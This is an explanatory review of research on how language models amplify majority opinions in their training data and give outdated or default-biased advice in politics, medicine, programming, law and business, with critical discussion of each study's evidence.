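In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of the training text of three open models by political leaning. Most documents had none. The pre-training data contained between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In two post-training datasets for OLMo 3, the ratios were 6.3 and 4.5 to one.

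The team then compared the text's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' own answers. They asked each model about 239 statements from European voting questionnaires, 30 times in each of 72 wordings. The correlation between text and answers averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of models and datasets.

Each of those correlations is based on only eight issues. The pre-training datasets also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. It is therefore hard to tell from these results whether the text caused the answers, and Ceron and colleagues do not claim that it did. A better test is to change the mixture of opinions in the training data and see whether the answers change too.

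### Training on a controlled mixture of opinions

Post-training is a natural place to run that test, because it often makes a model's answers more uniform. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models do worse than base models at tasks that call for unpredictability, such as producing random numbers, because they keep giving the same few answers. Human raters may contribute to this uniformity. According to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people who compare two equally correct answers tend to prefer the one that a base model is more likely to produce. But in that paper's own experiments, training on example answers did not always narrow a model's output and could make it too varied, depending on the model and the data.

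In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the training mixture directly. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which two groups' most common answers differed. They compared Democrats with Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They used half of the questions in training, each in 25 new wordings, and left out the rest.

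For each pair of groups, the researchers built eleven training sets. The first group's answers made up 0% of the first set, 10% of the second, and so on up to 100%, with the other group's answers filling the rest. They then trained three open base models of 7 to 8 billion weights, using up to three methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT):** the model learns to predict the example answer, as in pre-training.
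- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO):** the model sees both groups' answers and learns to make the chosen one more probable than the rejected one.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):** the model writes eight answers, and those that match a target answer earn a reward.

Every model began with SFT. Some stopped there, and others went on to DPO, GRPO, or both in either order, giving five training paths. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used an even mixture, so that any preference would come mostly from the final stage.

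The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, ignoring answers that match neither:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers that match each group's most common answer. The amplification score measures how far agreement shifts from p, the first group's share of the training set, toward the larger group. It is agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5.

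After supervised fine-tuning on a set with 60% Democratic answers, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.72, meaning it gave the Democratic answer to about 72 of every 100 questions. Its amplification score was therefore 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40% Democratic answers, the agreement score was 0.26, so the amplification was 0.14 toward Republican answers. On the education questions, a set with 80% of its answers from college graduates produced an agreement score of 0.97.

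The next table gives the amplification for each path in percentage points, averaged across the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions left out |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
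| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

If a model gave the majority's answer to every question, its average would be 25 points. SFT alone therefore took the models about three fifths of the way from matching the mixture to ignoring the minority. On the questions left out of training, the models still moved towards the majority group, but not far enough to match the mixture, so those scores are negative.

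Part of the amplification comes from decoding. Liu and colleagues recorded only the most probable option for each question, which is the same as using a temperature of zero. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on all five paths, most of all for SFT. Some amplification remained, so training had also made the probabilities more lopsided than the data.

The order of the methods also mattered. The researchers suggest this may be because DPO makes a model very confident in its answers. If GRPO comes next, the eight answers it compares are nearly identical, so there is little difference in reward to learn from.

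Amplification mostly disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before choosing an option. Agreement with a group's answers then stayed close to that group's share of the training mixture, and fell slightly below it on the two training paths that ended in DPO. The models still took on a preference, giving a group's answers more often when the training set contained more of them.

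The result held with different random seeds, with models that had already been through post-training, and when the researchers added five times as many general-knowledge questions to the training data. But when they listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect mostly reversed as well, so that more Democratic answers in training led to more Republican answers in the test. The models seem to have learned largely which option number went with a question, and much less what the option said. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about values but better evidence about repetition, because a model that learns which number usually follows a question, and then gives that number nearly every time, is still exaggerating the majority in its training data.

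### Removing a preference once a model has it

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the preferences. They took eleven versions of Llama, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each one further on every mixture. A second round of SFT on a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic was enough to bring any version back to an even split.

DPO was much less effective. An even mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. On the paths that included GRPO, some models did not reach an even split with any mixture. With DPO followed by GRPO, this happened to 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the 11 Qwen versions and 8 of the 11 OLMo versions. That path had the least amplification in the earlier experiment, so a method that adds little bias can still be poor at removing existing bias.

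An early preference also made Llama harder to sway in conversation. The researchers added a line to the prompt that gave the opposing group's answer. Some versions also said that most people or most researchers chose it. The added line changed about 9% of answers in models that had been neutral after their first stage, but only 1% to 2% in models that had started with a clear preference.

Preferences can even spread through training data that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had pairs of "teacher" models with opposite preferences answer sets of 5,000 questions on commonsense reasoning, general knowledge or school mathematics, then trained smaller "student" models on the answers. The students moved slightly towards their teachers' opinions. The average gap between students of opposite teachers was 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points, compared with 63 points between the teachers. Filtering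 the answers for opinions would not have prevented this shift, because they contained none.

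## Superseded guidance in medicine, programming and law

If models tend to repeat what is most common in their training text, they should often give advice that the issuing body has since replaced. Medicine is a good field for checking this because medical organisations publish dated versions of their conclusions, so a researcher can see which version an answer matches. Without search, a leading model gave replaced advice in about 15% of its answers in one test, and models did so in up to 41% of answers in another. The 41% is weaker evidence because guessing alone could have produced 33% in that test.

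### Reviews whose conclusions changed

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, got the higher figure from the reviews of Cochrane, an international organisation that gathers and assesses research on medical questions. Cochrane updates many of its reviews as new trials appear, and sometimes the conclusion changes.

The team collected the summaries of all Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. A language model turned each one into a question and labelled the conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the topics more than once, and for 512 of those the verdict had changed. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512 by hand.

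Eight models then gave verdicts on the 512 questions without consulting any sources. The researchers scored each model against the newest label and again against the one it replaced, using F1, which falls when a model applies a label wrongly or misses a question that deserves it. The figures below are averages over the three labels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Score on old labels | Score on new labels | Answers matching the old label |
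|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |

The table gives only weak support to Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. Six of the eight scored higher on the old labels, but a model that picked labels at random would match the old label a third of the time and score about 33 on either set, and no figure in the table is far from those values.

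The two sets of labels also differ in how often each answer is correct. "Supported" is the right answer to 152 questions under the old labels and 221 under the new ones, mostly because questions that once lacked enough evidence now have an answer. A model that replied "supported" every time would score about 15 on the old labels and 20 on the new. That five-point gap requires no medical knowledge and is as large as most of the gaps in the table.

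The rest of the study provides better evidence. The models had to explain their verdicts, and in the explanations the team read, wrong answers often relied on reviews that were many years old. On the full set of questions, the average score for every year after 2016 was also lower than for any earlier year. The models' training data ran to 2023, so the cutoff can't explain a decline that began six years earlier.

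The researchers suspect that older reviews have had longer to spread across the web. They found that the earliest reviews appeared most often in OLMo 2's public training text. But OLMo 2 was also one of the two models that scored better on the new labels.

One of the 512 questions is whether probiotics protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. In 2014 Cochrane's reviewers concluded that probiotics prevent severe cases and reduce deaths, and that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice". In 2023 they rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate, particularly for the smallest and most premature babies, and called for more large trials. The label therefore changed from "supported" to "not enough information".

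Mistral 24B answered that probiotics can reduce the risk, and it cited the 2014 review by its year. The 2023 reviewers did not conclude that probiotics fail, so this advice isn't absurd. But parents deciding whether to agree to the treatment would get the impression that the question was settled, without learning that the doubts are greatest for babies like theirs.

### Successive versions of a guideline

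A three-label test can't easily tell an outdated answer from a bad guess. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, dealt with this by giving models some wrong answers that had never been anybody's advice. They built their test, TempoMed-Bench, in four steps:

1. They searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for articles that called themselves guidelines, and found 23,195.
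2. A language model picked out those that a professional society had issued and linked each one to the society's earlier guidelines on the same topic. This gave 3,411 chains of successive versions.
3. A model listed the recommendations that had changed between versions. A second model threw out any pair that did not concern the same disease, the same patients and the same decision, which left 721 changes.
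4. For each change, a model wrote an exam question with five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I do not know".

Each question names the guideline and its year. One describes a Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, a fatty liver and blood sugar in the diabetic range. Under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, she is not obese, because her BMI is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, a doctor can confirm excess fat from her waist measurement and diagnose clinical obesity.

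The table shows how often some of the models chose each option, in percent. The rest of the answers were invalid.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong options (both) | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 |

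GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation about ten times as often as either of the other wrong options. If it had been guessing when it didn't know the answer, it would have chosen all three wrong options about equally often. The smaller models' errors are more evenly spread, so more of them are probably guesses.

The comparison depends on how plausible the other wrong options were, and some were clearly implausible. In a published question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, one of these options is to remove human verification and skip the formal risk analysis. The current recommendation is also the longest and most thorough of the four options, so a model might choose it without having learned the guideline, which could inflate the 70.7%.

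Accuracy was steadily lower for newer guidelines, and no model showed a sharp drop at its cutoff. A model is therefore more likely to be wrong about a guideline published shortly before its cutoff than about one that is ten years old. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. Models may also guess correctly on some questions about guidelines they have never encountered, which would make any drop at the cutoff smaller.

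The researchers then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the outdated option the correct one. A model that had mostly memorised old guidance should have done well. Instead, accuracy was only 25% to 54% of what it had been for current guidance. GPT-5 fell from 79.7% to 37.7%. (The 79.7% is higher than the figure in the table, apparently because it leaves out invalid answers and "I do not know".)

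Guan and colleagues take this as a possible sign that models lose historical knowledge during training. The models may also have given too little weight to the year, since always choosing the current recommendation would produce wrong answers to the historical questions. Another of their experiments, which asked whether a recommendation agreed with the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026, supports this reading. An ideal model would answer "no" for the new recommendation until the year it was introduced and "yes" from then on, and do the reverse for the old one. GPT-5 did this in under 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern over the years.

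Hossain and colleagues found that including a date in the question often led models to name the right office-holder. A date seems much less reliable for getting the right clinical recommendation.

### A sharper change in one guideline

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, tested language models on changes to a COVID-19 treatment guideline from the Infectious Diseases Society of America. Its 363 multiple-choice questions covered differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training data ended before the second version, did much worse than newer models. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all scored above 90%.

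The study attributes the improvement to more recent training data. However, Llama 3.3 70B has more than five times as many weights as Llama 2 13B, and the newer models would probably do better even on medical questions whose answers had never changed. A fair test of the cutoff's effect would compare models of similar ability trained on text up to different dates.

The two studies' results may be compatible. People wrote an enormous amount about COVID-19 treatment within months, so a model trained soon afterwards would have plenty of text about the new advice. Few people outside the specialty write about a revised guideline on rectal cancer. A patient with an ordinary condition should probably expect accuracy closer to GPT-5's 71% across many guidelines than to its 90% on COVID-19 treatment.

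### Guidance revised within the past year

Most of these models are now old, and multiple-choice questions are a poor imitation of a consultation. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google Research, tested newer models with open-ended cases. They compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. Its editors had revised 283 of the American topics in between, and 140 of the revisions substantively changed the clinical advice. The researchers turned these changes into 630 patient cases.

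Seven Gemini models, working without search, followed the revised advice in 70.9% of cases on average. One of the seven, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded all the answers, including its own. On a separate set of 200 cases, its grades exactly matched physicians' grades 89% of the time.

In one case, a 57-year-old man has mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. Under the older American guidance, doctors would start medication at a risk of 10%, so he would get only lifestyle advice. The 2025 guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he should now get medication as well. The guideline also introduced a new risk calculator, but the old one puts his risk at 8.1%, so only the change in threshold affects his treatment. A chatbot using the old threshold would give plausible advice that leaves out the medication.

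### Deprecated code

Programmers call ready-made functions from collections known as libraries. When a library's maintainers replace a function, they usually mark the old one as deprecated. The old function keeps working for a while, but a later version of the library may remove it, which will break any program that still calls it.

Models often suggested deprecated functions in the past, and may still do so. Wang and colleagues' *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* found a rate of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries, according to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026). *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) reports 37.4% for GPT-3.5. That model dates from 2022, and the figures are a poor guide to current coding assistants.

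The cause probably hasn't gone away, though. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* also cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of the deprecated calls in their code. The rest stay in public code, where the next model can learn from them. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues saw the recency of the training data as the main cause of the problem. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that they also blamed the lack of live information about which functions are still current.

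The newest function may be the wrong one to use, because the version the programmer has installed may not include it. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write code for a particular version. In one task, the program has to compute a Bessel function, a standard function in physics. Newer versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch include it, but with an older version the programmer has to get it from another library, SciPy. Zencoder, a coding assistant, failed a task of this type even though it could search the web for the right call. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that the best models have a success rate of 48% to 51% on the whole benchmark.

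Software can catch many of these errors. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes a program that checks a model's generated code for deprecated functions. When it finds one, it discards everything from that point, inserts the replacement and has the model continue. This slows the assistant down and uses more tokens, but it works because a deprecated function has a fixed name and often a known replacement. Medical advice is much harder to screen because a chatbot can phrase the same outdated recommendation in many ways.

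### Amended and repealed law

Court decisions stay in the public record after the law they cite has changed, so legal text contains many superseded rules. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the law in force in September 2026. It found that 50.7% of all the decisions, and 67.1% of those from the Supreme Court, cite law that has since changed.

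Many of those changes are harmless. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave models the current text of a law instead of the text that applied to the case, scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10 on the 428 questions where the rule itself had changed, but did not fall on the 331 questions where only the wording had changed.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests what models do when the law changes after their training cutoff. The test includes 115 questions about amendments to German statutes. A language model drafted the questions, and legal experts rejected more than half of its drafts across the whole project.

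In one question, a landlord gives a tenant notice in February 2025, and the tenant objects by email on grounds of hardship. An email has been enough since 1 January 2025, but before then an objection had to be on paper with a handwritten signature. A tenant whose chatbot applied the old rule might conclude that the objection was invalid and move out.

Without search, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases but applied the right version of the law in only 13.9%. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 24% and 5%. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would give the right outcome about half the time. The models' lower scores suggest that they were applying the old rule, because the researchers chose questions where the old rule gives a different result.

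ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times. The prompt contributed to the confusion. It instructed the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to give a set reply if the information was insufficient. In this part of the experiment they received no legal texts, so declining every question would arguably have been correct.

The evidence on overruled court decisions is thinner. Prior and colleagues cite a test by Zhang and colleagues in which models were markedly more accurate on modern cases than on nineteenth-century ones. Accuracy also fell as the time between the original decision and the one that overruled it increased. The lower accuracy on older cases is the opposite of what one would expect if the models simply favoured old law.

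Models can also apply new law where they should apply old law. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021 and replaced several earlier statutes, but a court that hears a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016 may still have to use the earlier law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of real Chinese cases and asked which provisions applied. All nine scored above 70% on cases under the Civil Code and below 25% on cases under the earlier law. In most of their errors, the models applied the Code to a case that predated it.

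The models had the knowledge they needed. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or an earlier statute, the models were right at least 88% of the time. They also scored above 80% on the rules about which law applies when. A mild hint to consider which law applied raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from 13% to 50% at medium reasoning effort. The same hint raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from 1% to 11% at its highest reasoning effort.

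The Civil Code is newer and probably also more heavily discussed, so this result may reflect how often the text appears in training data more than a tendency to favor recent law. Favoring the newer text would usually help a tenant or patient asking about current rules.

### Age, rarity and poor reasoning

A chatbot answer that conflicts with current guidance may not come from older guidance. Vladika and colleagues give an example about preventive malaria drugs for people with sickle cell disease who live where malaria is common. Cochrane's reviewers found little evidence for or against routine use in 2006, but in 2019 they found the drugs beneficial. Llama 3.3 answered that current research does not recommend them. Vladika and colleagues present this answer as outdated knowledge, but it matches neither review.

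Some models have hardly learned the subject. In the Thai study, only five of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, could recall any Thai law without a search tool. The other open-weight models' errors are very weak evidence of whether a model tends to use old law over current law.

Advice can also be current but meant for another country. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a low risk of heart disease. American guidelines recommend a cholesterol-lowering statin for her, but British ones do not. A British patient who gets the American answer might assume the chatbot is out of date.

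Testing the same model with and without the new text measures the effect of age more directly. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* did this with GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization released its 2024 hepatitis B guideline, when the model could not have learned it. The researchers wrote five patient cases for which the 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommend different treatment. Agreement with the new guideline was 51% without the text and 91% with it. Five cases are very few, but most of the errors seem to have come from lacking the new guideline.

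The same step helped less in the larger Google study. When Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied the revised text, the average score rose from about 71% to about 86%, which eliminated roughly half of the failures. Some of the remaining failures may still be due to outdated training data, since a memorised answer can override a supplied one. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, also found that models given a new guideline often recognised the revision but did not fully follow it.

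Other mistakes look like errors of reasoning. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a woman whose blood counts were still falling three days after a caesarean. According to the guideline given to the model, this pointed to leukaemia rather than a complication of pregnancy. The model diagnosed the complication anyway and did not mention leukaemia.

On the Google team's general set of 3,200 cases, which were not chosen for outdated advice, the same seven models missed the recommended care 17% to 28% of the time without search or guidelines. The average was 29% for cases with recently revised advice. The grading differed a little between the two sets, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the errors on revised advice would have happened without any revision.

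The same caution applies to a widely reported audit in the journal *BMJ Open*. According to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, researchers asked five chatbots 50 health questions each in February 2025. Experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% judged highly problematic. The answers were worded confidently, and the chatbots declined only two questions.

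The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the rate for ordinary questions may be lower. They also did not separate outdated answers from answers that had never been right, but the results by subject suggest that outdated guidance may not have been the main problem. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, even though official advice on both changes often. They did worst on nutrition and athletic performance, where many people publish confident advice that no medical body ever endorsed.

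## Advice that repeats widely held views

Business advice, like much nutrition and fitness advice, has no official version to compare with a chatbot's answer. Researchers can instead change the facts of a case and see whether the advice changes, or leave out an important fact and see what assumption the advice is based on.

### Seven business dilemmas

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, made seven leading models choose between opposed business strategies. The models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the researchers ran 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. A summary of the study, University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, lists the seven choices:

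- exploration (looking for new opportunities) or exploitation (getting more out of existing strengths)
- centralisation or decentralisation
- short term or long term
- competition or collaboration
- radical or incremental change
- differentiation (offering something distinctive) or commodification (competing on low cost)
- automation or augmentation (using AI to help workers instead of replacing them)

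The researchers varied the type of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate, and the prompt, which was either an open question or a request to weigh pros and cons. They expected that a model would choose differently for different companies if it reasoned from the details.

Almost all the models recommended differentiation over low cost, and they nearly always recommended augmentation over automation. They also tended to recommend long-term strategies, even where the company's survival might depend on short-term measures. Their recommendations clearly differed only on exploration versus exploitation, with ChatGPT tending towards exploration and other models towards exploitation. Romasanta and colleagues report that better prompts and more detail about the company had a limited effect on the recommendations.

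This is worrying for a baker with two months' cash left, but the study tests only whether advice varies, not whether it is right. If most of the companies should differentiate, a good consultant would usually say so too. The labels may also affect the answers. Few people would choose "commodification" for their own firm, while "cost leadership", the usual name for competing on price, sounds respectable. The order of the options can matter too. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) reports that ChatGPT consistently prefers the first option it is given, although averaging over differently worded prompts cancels this out.

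*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a small single-author pilot that followed up on the larger study, found a different effect from company details. It put four of the dilemmas to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 240 runs. Specific information about the organisation completely reversed GPT-4o's recommendation, and the share of its answers that were direct rose from 72% to 98%. Claude kept favouring collaboration even when told to argue for ruthless competition. The pilot has too few runs to overturn the larger study, but it suggests that the effect of context depends on what the context contains.

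Language models seem to tailor investment advice to personal details fairly well. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles, which differed in risk preference, home country, experience, gender and interest in sustainability. The models generally matched the portfolio's risk to the investor, and larger models did this better. Some results were consistent with home bias, the common habit of investing too much in one's own country. Investment advice may differ from business strategy partly because "take less risk if you are cautious" is itself among the most repeated advice in personal finance, so a model can adapt to the investor while repeating the common view.

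### What happens without a forced choice

When Romasanta and colleagues let the models avoid choosing between two strategies, the models often recommended doing both, for example competing on distinctiveness and on low cost. Strategy researchers consider such mixtures risky because they leave a company without clear priorities. A human adviser asked to pick one might instead object that the choice depends on the circumstances, which is useful only if the adviser says which ones.

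Models also drop caveats in practical settings without being told to. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether four recent models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed caution about inferring cause and effect. They did so in 92% to 100% of trials in academic contexts, but in only 7% to 18% when giving practical advice. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships raised the rate for practical advice to between 71% and 100%. The models were evidently able to give the caveat but left it out when someone seemed to want a recommendation.

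*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, cites research in which models generated and assessed strategic proposals about as well as experienced professionals, especially for new businesses. But even a good proposal may be one the model would have given to any company.

### The country a chatbot assumes

An assumption about the user's country is easier to check than a business strategy, because tax rules from the wrong country are usually useless to the user. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", without naming a country. They gave each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones.

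They ran every prompt under three conditions: without a system prompt, with an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 responses relied on. The table gives averages across the seven models, in percent.

| Condition | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country or region | Several countries | General principles |
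|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no system prompt | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| Chinese, no system prompt | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| English, one answer only | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

The language of the question mattered more than the developer's country. The Chinese developers' models used American rules 81% of the time when they had to give a single answer in English, and the American developers' models did so 70% of the time. Under every condition, including the helpful-assistant instruction, all seven models were more likely to use Chinese rules when asked in Chinese, and American rules when asked in English.

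The results also give a rough idea of how much a forced choice can exaggerate a default. In English, the instruction to give one answer tripled the share of responses based on American rules. In Chinese, it made almost no difference, because half the responses already used Chinese rules. A study that used only forced choices would have missed that, without the instruction, English answers usually covered several countries or none.

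The prompts are bare phrases, but a real question often contains a clue to the user's country, such as a currency or the name of a benefit. A default can also be a sensible guess, since most people who ask about pensions in Mandarin probably live in China. But the guess is wrong for a Mandarin speaker in Canada, who may not notice if the answer never names the country it is about. English speakers have the same problem. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season that accountants were correcting AI guidance that applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers.

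*WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer people's questions, reasonably penalizes answers that assume the user is American. If a question gives no sign of a country, an answer loses credit for relying on American agencies or dollar limits unless it clearly says that the information is American or prompts the user to check local rules.

### Popular programming tools

Coding assistants have a similar default when the user doesn't say which language or library to use. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They began with 525 Python tasks that did not name the libraries in the reference solution, and collected three answers per task from each model.

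All eight models most often used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which are popular libraries for handling and plotting data. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The share of answers that used it could be much lower, because each task had 24 answers and apparently counted if any of them used NumPy. Twist and colleagues also took each model's use of only 32 to 39 libraries as a sign of low diversity, since thousands are in wide use. But the reference solutions used 34, so the models' range was about normal for these tasks.

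The better evidence comes from five larger projects for which programmers generally consider Python a poor choice, because the software has to be fast or needs close control of memory. Eight models each wrote the initial code for each project 100 times, and Python was the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a language designed for this sort of work. On a trading platform that had to react with minimal delay, five of the eight models used Python every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the main exception, using Java in 63% of its answers and Python in 7%.

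The researchers separately asked the models to list the best languages for each project. The top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. The models often named a more suitable language but wrote the program in Python.

A popular tool is sometimes the better choice even when a rival seems technically superior, because more people maintain it and more colleagues can read the code. The assistant is also likely to make fewer mistakes with it, since *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that assistants succeed more often with mainstream languages and frameworks than with niche ones. For a beginner who will depend on the chatbot to fix the program later, a working Python version may be more useful than a faster Rust version that neither can repair. These advantages don't help much with the trading platform, where speed was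 the main requirement.

The preference also seems weaker when models work inside existing software. Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 code changes that AI agents had proposed to real projects in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, and found a diverse set of libraries. The agents added a new library in only 1.3% of the changes, so much of that diversity may reflect what the projects already used. The result is still useful to programmers, because it means an assistant can follow a project's existing choices.

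### Asking a second chatbot

A baker who doubts one chatbot's advice can ask another company's chatbot, but this helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

AI models often give identical answers to everyday questions. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers from 65 models made by 30 companies. When asked which book will change your life, the models named Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. They gave computer science in 90% of answers about what to study, and an index fund in 98% of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000. When told to avoid the obvious answer, the models mostly gave the same second choice, although specific details about the user's situation did change the answers. The experiment was one person's work and did not include the system prompts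 that consumer chatbots have, but an independent recount of the data found the same pattern.

Longer answers are harder to compare. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and found that different companies' models wrote strikingly similar responses, sometimes sharing whole phrases. It measured similarity by converting each response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier study used responses to unrelated requests as its baseline. Two poems about time will be more alike than a poem and a recipe, even if the poems express different ideas. When the critics compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still met the 2025 paper's threshold for similarity. Ordinary pairs of responses met it two to three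 times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but the critics do not consider the question settled.

Agreement on wrong answers matters most to someone checking advice, and the evidence for it is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more similar errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

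Some arithmetic shows what this does to a second opinion. Suppose two chatbots each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both would be right 49% of the time, and they would agree on a wrong option 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3). An answer they agreed on would be right with this probability:

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.03) ≈ 94%

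Now suppose that when one chatbot is wrong, the other is wrong too 80% of the time, and that they then choose the same wrong option 87% of the time, as in the Colombian test. Both are right 64% of the time, and they agree on a wrong option 21% of the time:

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.21) ≈ 75%

Agreement has raised the baker's reasonable confidence from 70% to 75%, when it might have raised it to 94%. Only the 87% figure comes from a real test, and the actual increase will vary with the subject.

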